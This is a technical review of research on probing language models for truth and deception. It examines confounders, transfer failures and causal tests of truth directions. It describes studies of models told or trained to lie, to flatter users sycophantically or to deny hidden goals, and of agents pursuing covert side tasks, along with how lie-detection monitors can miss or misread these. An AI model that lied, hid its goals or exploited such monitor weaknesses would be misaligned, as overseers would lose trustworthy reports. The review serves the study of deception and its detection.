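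The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of its advantage. The probe might also have read a copy of the bit that the model retained from the prompt. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two queue lengths. A mixed probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 before reaching 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying, although no model lied reliably in that version.

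When two labels are aliased, a probe may follow either one. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B different system prompts and trained a new ally-only probe for each. Under one of these prompts, the new probe and an older probe from a reference prompt were both 100% accurate on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 for truth and the older one scored 0.986. A researcher therefore can't tell from a perfect result on held-out honest data which kind of probe they have found.

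The mixed probe detected truth better than the ally-only probe, but its direction was less effective for steering. Steering along it had almost no effect on the Gemma model that always lied to rivals. In a model that lied because its prompt told it to, steering along the mixed direction at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% on trials where the bit was 1, while the ally-only direction moved it between 16% and 93%. Applying the same push on every trial could simply favour the answer "1", so even the larger effect is not evidence that the model uses a truth signal.

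Instructions to lie create the same ambiguity in ordinary factual tasks. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to assess statements truthfully, neutrally or deceptively. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on plain statements fell from 97% under the truthful instruction to 10% under the deceptive one. They trained separate probes for each instruction and tested them on topics left out of training. The probes could predict the instructed answer, "True" or "False", under all three instructions in both Llama and Gemma-2-9B.

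Long and colleagues infer that, under a deceptive instruction, the middle layers preserve the facts and later layers select the opposite word. Their probes cannot establish this because the label under that instruction is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe could succeed either by decoding the truth and reversing it or by decoding the planned answer. Applying one fixed probe under both truthful and deceptive instructions would help distinguish these possibilities. If the probe kept predicting the instructed answer, it would be tracking the answer, since the facts don't change with the instruction.

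They also found SAE features, which they call deception-associated, whose average activity differed sharply between truthful and deceptive prompts. But the prompts differ in words such as "honest" and "dishonest", and the averages combine true and false statements, so the features may track the instruction. The study includes no interventions to test whether the models use these features.

### The model's judgement of its own answer

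A probe for answer correctness may instead detect whether the model would endorse its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled eight answers to each of a set of questions about mathematics and film actors, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer where both occurred. A separate prompt asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. The activations came from the end of the answer, before this prompt.

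In four models, Lu computed a difference-in-means direction between correct and incorrect answers in one subject and tested it on the other. The test cases were correct answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. In all eight transfers, the direction tended to rank the wrong answers higher (AUROCs of 0.567–0.874 for this reversed order), the opposite of what a direction for correctness should do. It did so although its training labels did not record the model's judgement.

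To separate correctness from endorsement, Lu compared the average activations of four groups: A (correct, endorsed), B (correct, rejected), C (wrong, endorsed) and D (wrong, rejected).

judgement direction = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

correctness direction = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

On the conflicting cases in the other subject, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with AUROCs of 0.572–0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.167–0.441, all below chance.

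Overlapping directions could produce this reversal even if the activations encode correctness. Suppose correctness adds (1, 0) to an activation and an error subtracts it, while endorsement adds (2, 2) and rejection subtracts it. A correct but rejected answer gives (−1, −2), and a wrong but endorsed one gives (1, 2). Projecting onto the correctness direction, (1, 0), ranks the wrong answer higher because endorsement also moves activations along that direction.

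Whether tracking the model's own judgement is a fault depends on the detector's purpose. That judgement is close to what a lie detector needs, because a lie conflicts with what the model believes. A hallucination detector that tracks it will miss confident errors. Lu selected cases of confident disagreement, so the results don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

### Steering towards the truth without encoding it

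*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) used DAS, the method that trains directions for patching, on the task of judging whether arithmetic is correct. In three models, DAS found a subspace, or set of directions, that could steer wrong judgements towards right ones. On new examples, one probe on the subspace predicted the model's answer perfectly, but another predicted the true answer only at chance. The paper concludes that the subspace encodes the model's prediction rather than arithmetic truth.

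Suppose a model wrongly rejects 17 + 25 = 42. If a researcher patches in activity from an equation that the model rightly accepted, the model may now accept 17 + 25 = 42 too. The patch only needs to carry the verdict "correct", because the researcher already knows that this verdict is right and chose the source accordingly.

The two probe results also imply that the model's predictions carried almost no information about the truth on the test examples. If the model had been right on 80% of them, anyone who could read its predictions perfectly would also have matched the truth 80% of the time, but performance on truth was at chance. The model may not have worked out the correct answers, or it may have held them outside the subspace. When the models wrote out their reasoning, their answers improved, and the study found that this reasoning bypassed the subspace.

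Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found the reverse case in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, which introduced the ChainSearch task. Some directions predicted whether a small model's reasoning was on the right track, but none consistently improved it, even when the researchers optimised a direction for that purpose.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two labels, "true" and "false", has no suitable label for statements whose truth a model hasn't learned. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The models can't have learned whether these are true, so the researchers labelled them "neither".

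Conformal prediction let the binary probes abstain by returning a set of plausible labels designed to include the right one at a chosen rate. If the set did not contain exactly one of "true" and "false", the answer counted as "neither". Even so, the probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. A high truth score therefore doesn't show that a model has any relevant knowledge.

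Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a probe with three labels that did much better, and they argue that models don't encode truth and falsehood as opposites. Their evidence is that the direction separating true statements from everything else was not the reverse of the direction separating false statements from everything else. But adding a third class can produce this result by itself. Suppose truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of one axis, with average activations of (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, and the average for "neither" is (0, 2). Subtracting the mean of the other two classes gives directions of (1.5, −1) for truth and (−1.5, −1) for falsehood. Their cosine similarity is about −0.38, whereas exactly opposite directions would have a similarity of −1.

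The third class may also reflect unfamiliar names rather than missing knowledge. Testing real but obscure facts would help separate the two, and the researchers call for more natural examples.

### Topic, format and length

Comparing answers to the same question controls for topic. Lu subtracted the wrong answer's activation from the correct answer's, which cancels anything that shifts both equally, such as the question's subject or difficulty. The judgement direction still transferred better than the correctness direction in all eight cases, so differences between questions don't explain that result. The same comparison would show how much of the medical probes' scores in Vankadaru and colleagues' study came from recognising the question set.

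Format includes the symbols used for answers. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, each prompt assigned two new letters to the values 0 and 1, so no letter always meant the same thing. A probe could not succeed just by recognising a fixed letter. Format also includes the place where the probe reads. When von Klinski and colleagues moved the Marks/Bürger truth probe from the statement's last token to the marker that ends the reply, its shared-prompt score rose from 0.607 to 0.898. Its compliance score rose only from 0.070 to 0.164, so a better reading position did not remove that confounder. (Negation is another change of form that can reverse a probe, and it matters most when a probe moves to new kinds of statement.)

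The directions for style and truth can overlap within an attention head. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used probes to choose heads for each property. In heads sensitive to both, the average directions for style and truth overlapped more than in other heads. The reported p-value of 0.0011 doesn't match the reported t-statistic of 2.71, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of at least 0.007, but the difference may still be real. The overlap would help explain why steering a model towards Shakespearean English also made its answers less truthful.

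Length can be a strong unintended cue. Suppose true answers average 12 words and false ones 8, both roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. A detector that only counted words would have an AUROC of 0.76. Length-matched pairs prevent this. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" have six words each, so counting words can't tell them apart. Tokens are a better unit than words, since models may split the two names differently. Shen and colleagues chose their truth heads using pairs that they describe as sharing style, logic and length. This matching is meant to remove length as a cue, but it doesn't show which heads unmatched data would have favoured.

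Lu checked length more directly by adjusting the probe scores for the number of tokens and the average probability of the answer. The gap between the judgement and correctness directions remained in all eight transfers, and also when Lu matched the conflicting answers on the total token count of question and answer. Length therefore doesn't explain why those directions follow the model's judgement.

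Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad matched length in a steering test. After a beginning such as "The city of Riga is in", they pushed the activation towards "true" or "false" and measured the change Δ in the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending with the same number of tokens. The effect specific to the correct ending is

[Δ(correct, push to true) − Δ(random, push to true)] − [Δ(correct, push to false) − Δ(random, push to false)].

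Matching the endings' lengths matters because a longer ending has more token probabilities for the push to change. At the strongest dose, the average size of this effect was 0.439 standard deviations for the new probe's direction and 0.155 for the difference in means. These averages ignore the sign, so they don't show that pushing towards "true" always favoured the correct ending. A random ending is also a weak control, because a direction that made any country more likely would favour "Latvia" over random tokens. Comparing "Latvia" with "Estonia" would test whether the direction favours the true country.

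None of these studies isolates length as a cause of truth probes' success. Doing so would take a test like the ones for likelihood and compliance, using one set of short true answers and long false ones, and another set with the lengths reversed. A probe that tracked truth would score about equally well on both sets.

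## Do components chosen on one kind of question work on another?

A truth detector is most useful on statements that nobody has labelled, and these often differ from its training data. Detectors can transfer well between topics, such as from cities to scientific facts, but adding the word "not" to statements can be enough to make a detector fail.

### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA-30B's activations for plain statements about several topics, then tested them on a topic left out of training and on negated versions of that topic's statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The ranges cover three late layers.

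| Left-out topic | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Although the further training included the plain version of every test statement and negated statements from the other topic, the probes did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in data like the training set. An accuracy of 37% also means that the probes tended to get negated statements backwards.

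Lennart Bürger and co-authors proposed an explanation in 2024 that involves two directions. The general truth direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The polarity direction also separates them, but true and false switch sides when the statements are negated. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) re-examined this explanation in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

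Suppose an activation has one coordinate for each direction, and k is the size of the polarity coordinate:

| Statement | Truth axis | Polarity axis |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | k |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −k |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | 1 | −k |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | k |

In this example, the polarity axis records whether the city and country belong together, which makes it similar to the likelihood confounder. Despite its name, the axis doesn't record whether a statement contains "not".

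The difference in means for the plain statements is (2, 2k). A probe along that direction gives true negated statements a score of 2 − 2k² and false ones the opposite score. If k is 0.5, the true ones score 1.5 and the probe works. If k is 1, every negated statement scores 0. If k is 2, the true ones score −6 and the probe misclassifies every negated statement. Testing on plain statements doesn't expose the problem, because the probe classifies them correctly for any k. Training on plain and negated statements together gives the direction (2, 0), which correctly classifies true and false statements of both kinds.

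In a real model, the balance between the general and polarity directions changes with depth. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using plain statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4–10 had an AUROC near 0, and the probes started to work only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%, which corresponds to a k of just under 2. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the polarity direction.

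A high score on plain statements therefore doesn't show which layer will transfer to other kinds of question. But depth doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because their probes read layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model.

Transfer may depend more on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. Transfer failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. It succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

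They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe barely better than guessing would pass. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced, so a probe on a later layer might have passed on more topics. The trend with capability is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of layer choice.

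Probes trained on simple statements can also transfer to a model's own answers, though the benefits are modest. Bao and colleagues sampled answers to TriviaQA questions from Llama-3.1-8B, of which 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones.

### Is there one truth direction for all tasks?

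Changing the task can reduce transfer more than changing the wording. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes transferred between similar general-knowledge datasets but poorly between most others. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and more similar pairs tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). When the researchers made the probes sparse with an L1 penalty, most pairs shared less than 15% of their coordinates.

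The lack of shared coordinates is weak evidence that the truth signals are separate, because an L1 penalty makes the choice between correlated coordinates almost arbitrary, as it did with H-neurons.

Azizian and colleagues' tests on left-out tasks are more persuasive. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Combining the six tasks' separate directions didn't close the gap, even with weights fitted to the seventh task. A more complex detector, which routed each input among 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

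A single linear probe trained on all seven tasks performed nearly as well as the task-specific probes, but this doesn't imply that the tasks share a signal. Suppose truth changes only the first coordinate in arithmetic and only the second in trivia. The direction (1, 1) works perfectly for both, even though their signals are separate, but it fails on a third task where truth changes a different coordinate. Distinguishing a shared signal from a collection of separate ones requires testing the probe on a task left out of training.

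Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, reported more encouraging results on tasks left out of training. They trained probes for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 41 datasets and tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds of task, such as summarisation. Accuracy averaged about 70%, compared with 54% for a probe trained only on TruthfulQA and 65% for asking the model directly. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each. Adding the test datasets to the training data raised accuracy to 79%, so the probe trained on the original 41 had still missed some information that a probe could use.

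The two studies' results may differ partly because their wrong answers came from different sources. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own errors, which were presumably plausible to the model. Liu and colleagues used supplied answers, and GPT-4 wrote the false ones for many datasets, so a probe could transfer between those datasets partly by detecting machine-written text. Liu and colleagues also trained on far more datasets, which may have helped them find a more general direction.

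A more flexible probe may transfer better between similar tasks. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that small nonlinear probes trained only on TriviaQA outperformed conventional probes in five of six tests on two other question-answering datasets. But those datasets may be similar enough to TriviaQA to make transfer relatively easy, so the result doesn't show that a nonlinear probe trained on trivia would work on arithmetic.

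Differences between datasets can also be mistaken for differences between kinds of error. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), difference-in-means directions were about seven times more similar within a dataset than between datasets. The paper attributes this to different types of hallucination. But examples from one dataset usually also share a prompt template and labelling rules, which could produce the same pattern. Comparing several types of hallucination under one template would help separate the two explanations.

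### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that some truth directions separate true from false in every domain, while others do so in several domains or only one. A probe trained on a single domain may learn a mixture of these directions.

They tested five types of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100 °C at sea level), logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C), fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical (whether an action is wrong). They also built two datasets of lies:

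- **Sycophantic lying.** The model answers a science or mathematics question, then sees it again from a user who claims expertise and suggests an answer. It lies if it abandons its original answer for the user's. In the honest examples, the user suggests the model's original answer, so agreeing with the user is not a cue.
- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement goes against this request, so the dataset labels it a lie.

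In Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five types of truth transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each.

Some of the good transfer may come from how the researchers made the false statements. For four of the five types, they asked a language model to write true claims and then make them false, often by adding "not". A probe could gain accuracy on all four by treating "not" as a sign of falsehood. This can't explain near-perfect transfer, because other statements were made false by changing a name or number. Testing on true statements that contain "not" would show how much it contributes.

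The expectation-inverted results can't be read the same way as the sycophancy results, because all the labels are reversed. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 on the expectation-inverted dataset. A score of 0.55 could mean the probe responds partly to truth and partly to what the prompt asks for. The jointly trained probe had to rank true statements higher in the five ordinary domains and false statements higher in this one. Its success shows that one direction can predict the labels in all six domains, but that direction can't be tracking literal truth alone.

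Deception probes have transferred poorly in other studies too. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* reports that probes for five models had mean AUROCs of 0.88–0.91 on new examples from their own dataset, but averaged 0.468 across 30 transfers to other datasets. Eleven transfers scored below 0.5. Because the other 19 scored at least 0.5, those eleven must have averaged about 0.41 or less, so some probes probably ranked lies and honest statements in reverse. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts induced the lying, but that detectors using activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie. The role-play failures that von Klinski and colleagues found are also consistent with poor transfer.

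Chat training may make sycophantic lies harder to detect with a factual probe. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on the four non-ethical types had an AUROC of 0.74 for sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, before chat training, and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The result is less robust in Qwen models, where the corresponding change appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

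### Why ordinary similarity can mislead

Two probe directions can look unrelated yet make almost identical predictions. Ying and colleagues therefore compared directions a and b using

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √((aᵀΣa)(bᵀΣb)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This measure, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, gives little weight to axes along which the activations hardly vary.

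Suppose one axis has a variance of 1 and another has a variance of 0.0001, and two probes have directions (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 100)/101, or −0.98, so they seem almost opposite. Their covariance-weighted cosine similarity is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01), or +0.98. The second axis varies too little to affect the scores much, so the two probes nearly always agree.

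Across pairs of domains, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. For example, probes trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth, although the directions for the two kinds of truth had an ordinary cosine similarity near zero. This weakens Azizian and colleagues' argument based on low cosine similarity, but not their evidence from left-out tasks.

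The R² of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, the other will do well to the extent that it agrees with the first. Training that first probe requires labelled examples from the test domain, so the similarity can help explain why a transfer succeeded or failed, but it can't predict transfer to a domain with no labels.

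### Finding and steering general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues trained probes on all domains to isolate general directions, removing each direction before finding the next, much as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. They found five perpendicular directions that worked across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test of deception about insider trading. They then removed the general directions, trained probes on one domain at a time, and found directions that worked well in that domain but were near chance in others.

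They also erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth. Probes for the other types still worked in their own domains but transferred to only some other domains. This supports the idea of partly shared directions. However, a direction that works on only one dataset may reflect that dataset's wording rather than a distinct kind of truth.

Ying and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect a model's answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with an answer of the same type from another question, such as another person's name. They steered at layer 15 and measured the change in

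log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

The domain-specific directions raised this gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The domain-specific directions that helped did so mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

These effects are small. A rise of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05, so odds of 3 to 1 become about 3.15 to 1, while a fall of 0.07 reduces them to about 2.8 to 1. Steering had almost no effect when the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The effects were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model was initially most confident in the right answer. Steering therefore changed the model's confidence more than its choice of answer.

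The experiment used one layer and one steering strength, and the general direction might work better at another layer. The paper reports no comparison with random directions, so it is unclear how much of a 0.05 change a push of the same size in a random direction would cause. The wrong answers also came from unrelated questions, so a direction that made irrelevant names less likely could widen the gap without distinguishing a true answer from a plausible false one.

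The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because the data for the general direction included sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered the gap even more than the general one did. Ying and colleagues suggest that mixing sycophancy with factual truth may explain the general direction's harmful effect. A general direction computed only from factual domains would test this.

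They also suggest that general directions may be mixtures of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output. Mixing in directions that have no effect would weaken steering but not reverse it. If a push along (1, 0) raises the gap by 1 and the second coordinate has no effect, an equally long push along (1, 1)/√2 still raises the gap by 0.71. The gap can fall only if another part of the mixture lowers it.

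Despite this result, a direction that transfers can still be useful for steering. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction that Marks and Tegmark derived from statements about cities strongly changed the model's verdicts about Spanish translations. However, that direction transferred between topics rather than between kinds of truth, and a verdict may be easier to change than a preference between two factual answers.

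### Interpreting success and failure

When a probe fails on a new kind of question, it should first be compared with a probe trained on that kind. If both fail, the model may not have computed the answer, or may not encode it linearly. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 when tested on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the first probe failed even though the information was readable.

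If the information is readable, the original probe may have learned a confounder or a mixture of general and specific truth signals, or the model may use separate signals for the two kinds of question. Further tests can help distinguish these explanations:

| Explanation | Original kind of question, with the confounder reversed | New kind of question, after training on many other kinds |
|---|---|---|
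| The probe learned a confounder | fails | may recover |
| The probe learned a mixture of truth signals | works | should recover |
| The kinds of question have separate truth signals | works | fails |

A model may have separate truth directions for different kinds of question and still judge truth by a single mechanism, because later layers could combine the directions. Poulis and colleagues found that the probe direction for the same factual statements became almost perpendicular to the original when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct and ended with "Answer:". To test for a shared mechanism, researchers could patch the component's activation from one kind of question into another and check whether the model's verdict changes to match.

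Successful transfer can be misleading too. *Rift* (2026) reports a deception probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that transferred between subjects such as geography and science with an AUROC of 1.0, but acknowledges that the probe may have recognised the template shared by all the lies. Transfer to a different format would make that explanation less likely, but the model might still never use the component, as with coordinate v in the toy model.

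## Does a truth detector need components that cause the answer?

A component that the model never uses could still make a good detector, just as a barometer can forecast rain without causing it. In the toy model, coordinate v has no effect on the answer but matches the truth for 98% of statements, compared with 90% for u, the coordinate that the model uses. Selecting by causal effect would pick u, which is the wrong component for a monitor. Its output would match every answer the model gives, including the wrong ones, so the monitor could never catch an error.

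### The case for prediction alone

Recent work on lie detection supports this view. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 mostly artificial transcripts, labelled by whether the model knowingly states a falsehood. In these transcripts, a lie contradicts either something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. They balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages. The probes use activations from six layers, and training determines the weights. The researchers didn't select components by their effect on the output.

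The probes were tested on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to pursue a hidden side task as well. On one benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. The gap was wider when false alarms had to be rare. At a 1% false alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, one probe caught 25–28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a language model reading the transcript did.

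The probes also worked where the transcript alone could not show whether a model was lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, so a false denial could read exactly like an honest one. The AUROCs were 0.904–0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. Seven of the models came from Cooney, whose activation-based detectors had performed poorly on them. The choice of test cases may explain part of the improvement, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor of the model's written reasoning had flagged and the honest denials that it had not. Detecting the lies may not have required internal activations. A score based on whether the model preferred to admit or deny when asked a follow-up question had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of the best probes.

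Making a detector more interpretable hasn't reliably made it generalise better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted that probes built on a few interpretable SAE features would transfer better to unfamiliar data, but *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025) reports that the team was mostly wrong. The team now judges methods by their results on proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal.

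### The causal ladder

A barometer can also mislead someone who knows only that low readings precede rain. Carrying it 100 metres uphill lowers its reading by about 12 hectopascals, as much as an approaching storm might, so that person will expect rain. Someone who knows that it measures air pressure can correct for altitude.

Joshi and colleagues argue that findings about a language model's internals need causal evidence to generalise. They use Pearl's ladder to sort the evidence. Let h be the activations in some layer and y the model's output, and let do(h := h̃) mean that a researcher sets the activations to h̃ instead of observing them.

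- **Association:** p(y | h) ≠ p(y)
- **Intervention:** p(y | do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(y)
- **Counterfactual:** what y would have been on one particular prompt if h had been h̃

The table extends their refusal example to all three rungs. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets a model to comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
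|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether this layer produces refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one successful jailbreak, which change would have made the model refuse? | An answer for that run | Other prompts |

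Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with this ladder. About half were worded in a way that could suggest a higher rung than the evidence reached. They inferred the claimed rung from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. The result therefore shows how easily readers could overinterpret the papers rather than how many findings are wrong.

One reply to the pragmatic view is that success on a proxy task means little if a method that fails at the real goal could also succeed at the task. In the game with allies and rivals, for example, a probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer score the same on ally trials, but only the truth probe still works on rival trials.

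However, intervening on the component during ally trials would not separate these explanations, because patching in a different value should change the model's reply whether the component represents the truth or the prescribed answer. Changing the input so that the truth and the prescribed answer differ does separate them. This is also an intervention, but it tests what changes the component, whereas patching tests what the component changes. Monitoring depends on the first relationship and steering on the second, so a component can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't affect the reply.

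Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier needs only a description of the activations that preserves linear separability, while steering requires finding the right subspace and editing individual facts requires finding the individual variables.

One reason to prefer components that the model uses for monitoring is that damage to them is easier to notice. Overwriting u would ruin the toy model's accuracy, but further training could overwrite v without making the answers any worse, so a detector that reads v could stop working unnoticed. Attention heads' probe scores have survived light fine-tuning, so the risk may be small for minor updates, but a monitor built on an unused component still needs retesting after each update.

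### A model instructed to lie

When a model lies, the components closest to its output encode the answer it will give, which is the opposite of what it treats as true. Selecting components by their effect on the output can therefore produce a detector that tracks the model's answer instead of what it treats as true.

Suppose a model is told either to be honest or to lie when judging whether statements are true. It has a truth signal t, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and an instruction signal i, which is +1 for honesty and −1 for lying. Later layers compute the planned answer, a = t × i. The margin between "true" and "false" equals a, so the model says "true" if a is positive. The model also keeps a copy of t, called s, that no other component uses.

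The fourth column below shows how much the margin changes when a signal goes from −1 to +1, averaged over equal numbers of true and false statements under both instructions. The last column shows the effect of copying the signal from an honest run into a lying run on the same statement.

| Signal | Matches truth when honest | Matches truth when lying | Average effect on the margin | Honest signal copied into the lying run |
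|---|---|---|---|---|
| t (truth) | 100% | 100% | 0 | no change |
| i (instruction) | 50% | 50% | 0 | the answer becomes truthful |
| a (planned answer) | 100% | 0% | +2 | the answer becomes truthful |
| s (unread copy of t) | 100% | 100% | 0 | no change |

Ranking by average effect selects a, which is wrong about every statement the model lies about. Copying signals between the honest and lying runs selects a and i. It misses t, which the model needs to lie reliably, because t is the same in both runs.

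A better causal test takes each signal from an honest run on a true statement and patches it into two runs on a false statement, one under each instruction. Under the honest instruction, patching either t or a changes the answer from "false" to "true". Under the instruction to lie, the model already answers "true", and patching t changes this to "false" while patching a has no effect. The average effect of t in the table is zero only because its effects under the two instructions cancel.

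Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that accurate beliefs help a deceiver as much as a truth-teller, so the output depends on more than belief. They would call an internal signal belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, consistent across subjects and used by the model to produce its output. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, similarly requires that a representation carry information, that the system use it, and that it can be wrong. The unread copy s doesn't meet the use requirement in either account, but it would still be useful to a monitor.

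Something like the switch from t to a appears in a real model. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told LLaMA-2-70B-chat either to be honest or to lie about simple statements, and trained truth probes on its attention heads. In the early and middle layers, some probes trained under one instruction were about 90% accurate under the other. After about layer 23, this accuracy fell sharply for many probes, to as low as 10%.

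They then copied head outputs from honest runs into lying runs. Patching all the heads in layers 19–23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. A search on 50 science statements narrowed these down to 46 heads, and patching only those gave 83% correct answers on the full set of science statements. On five other topics, patching the same heads gave 40–72%. These heads help control whether the model lies, but the method could not have found a truth signal that is the same whether the model is told to be honest or to lie.

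Other components that distinguish lying from honesty may track the instruction to lie. In examples from *Representations in Motion* (2026), a model told to lie sometimes gave a truthful answer anyway. Along the direction that separates honest from lying prompts, its activations resembled those of a successful lie, so a monitor using that direction would raise a false alarm. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that zeroing a few of the 84 heads in three layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct noticeably reduced the model's ability to lie. Those heads are good places to intervene, but a head that helps produce lies doesn't necessarily show which statements are false.

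The monitor already has the model's reply, so it needs only the truth signal from inside the model. In the example, it would flag any reply that disagrees with t. Hollinsworth and colleagues make a related comparison without locating t. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", supply "Yes" and "No" as alternative answers, and subtract the probe's score for "No" from its score for "Yes".

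### How far does correlation guide the search?

Correlational statistics can help to decide where to steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets, of which 26 concerned personality and attitudes, seven safety and five truthfulness. At each layer, they used half of a dataset to compute the difference in means, μ, between activations for desired and undesired answers. They also computed a signal-to-noise ratio,

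SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of desired + total variance of undesired).

On the other half, they added λμ to the activations at several strengths λ and measured the margin between the desired and undesired answers. Steerability is the slope of the average margin with respect to λ.

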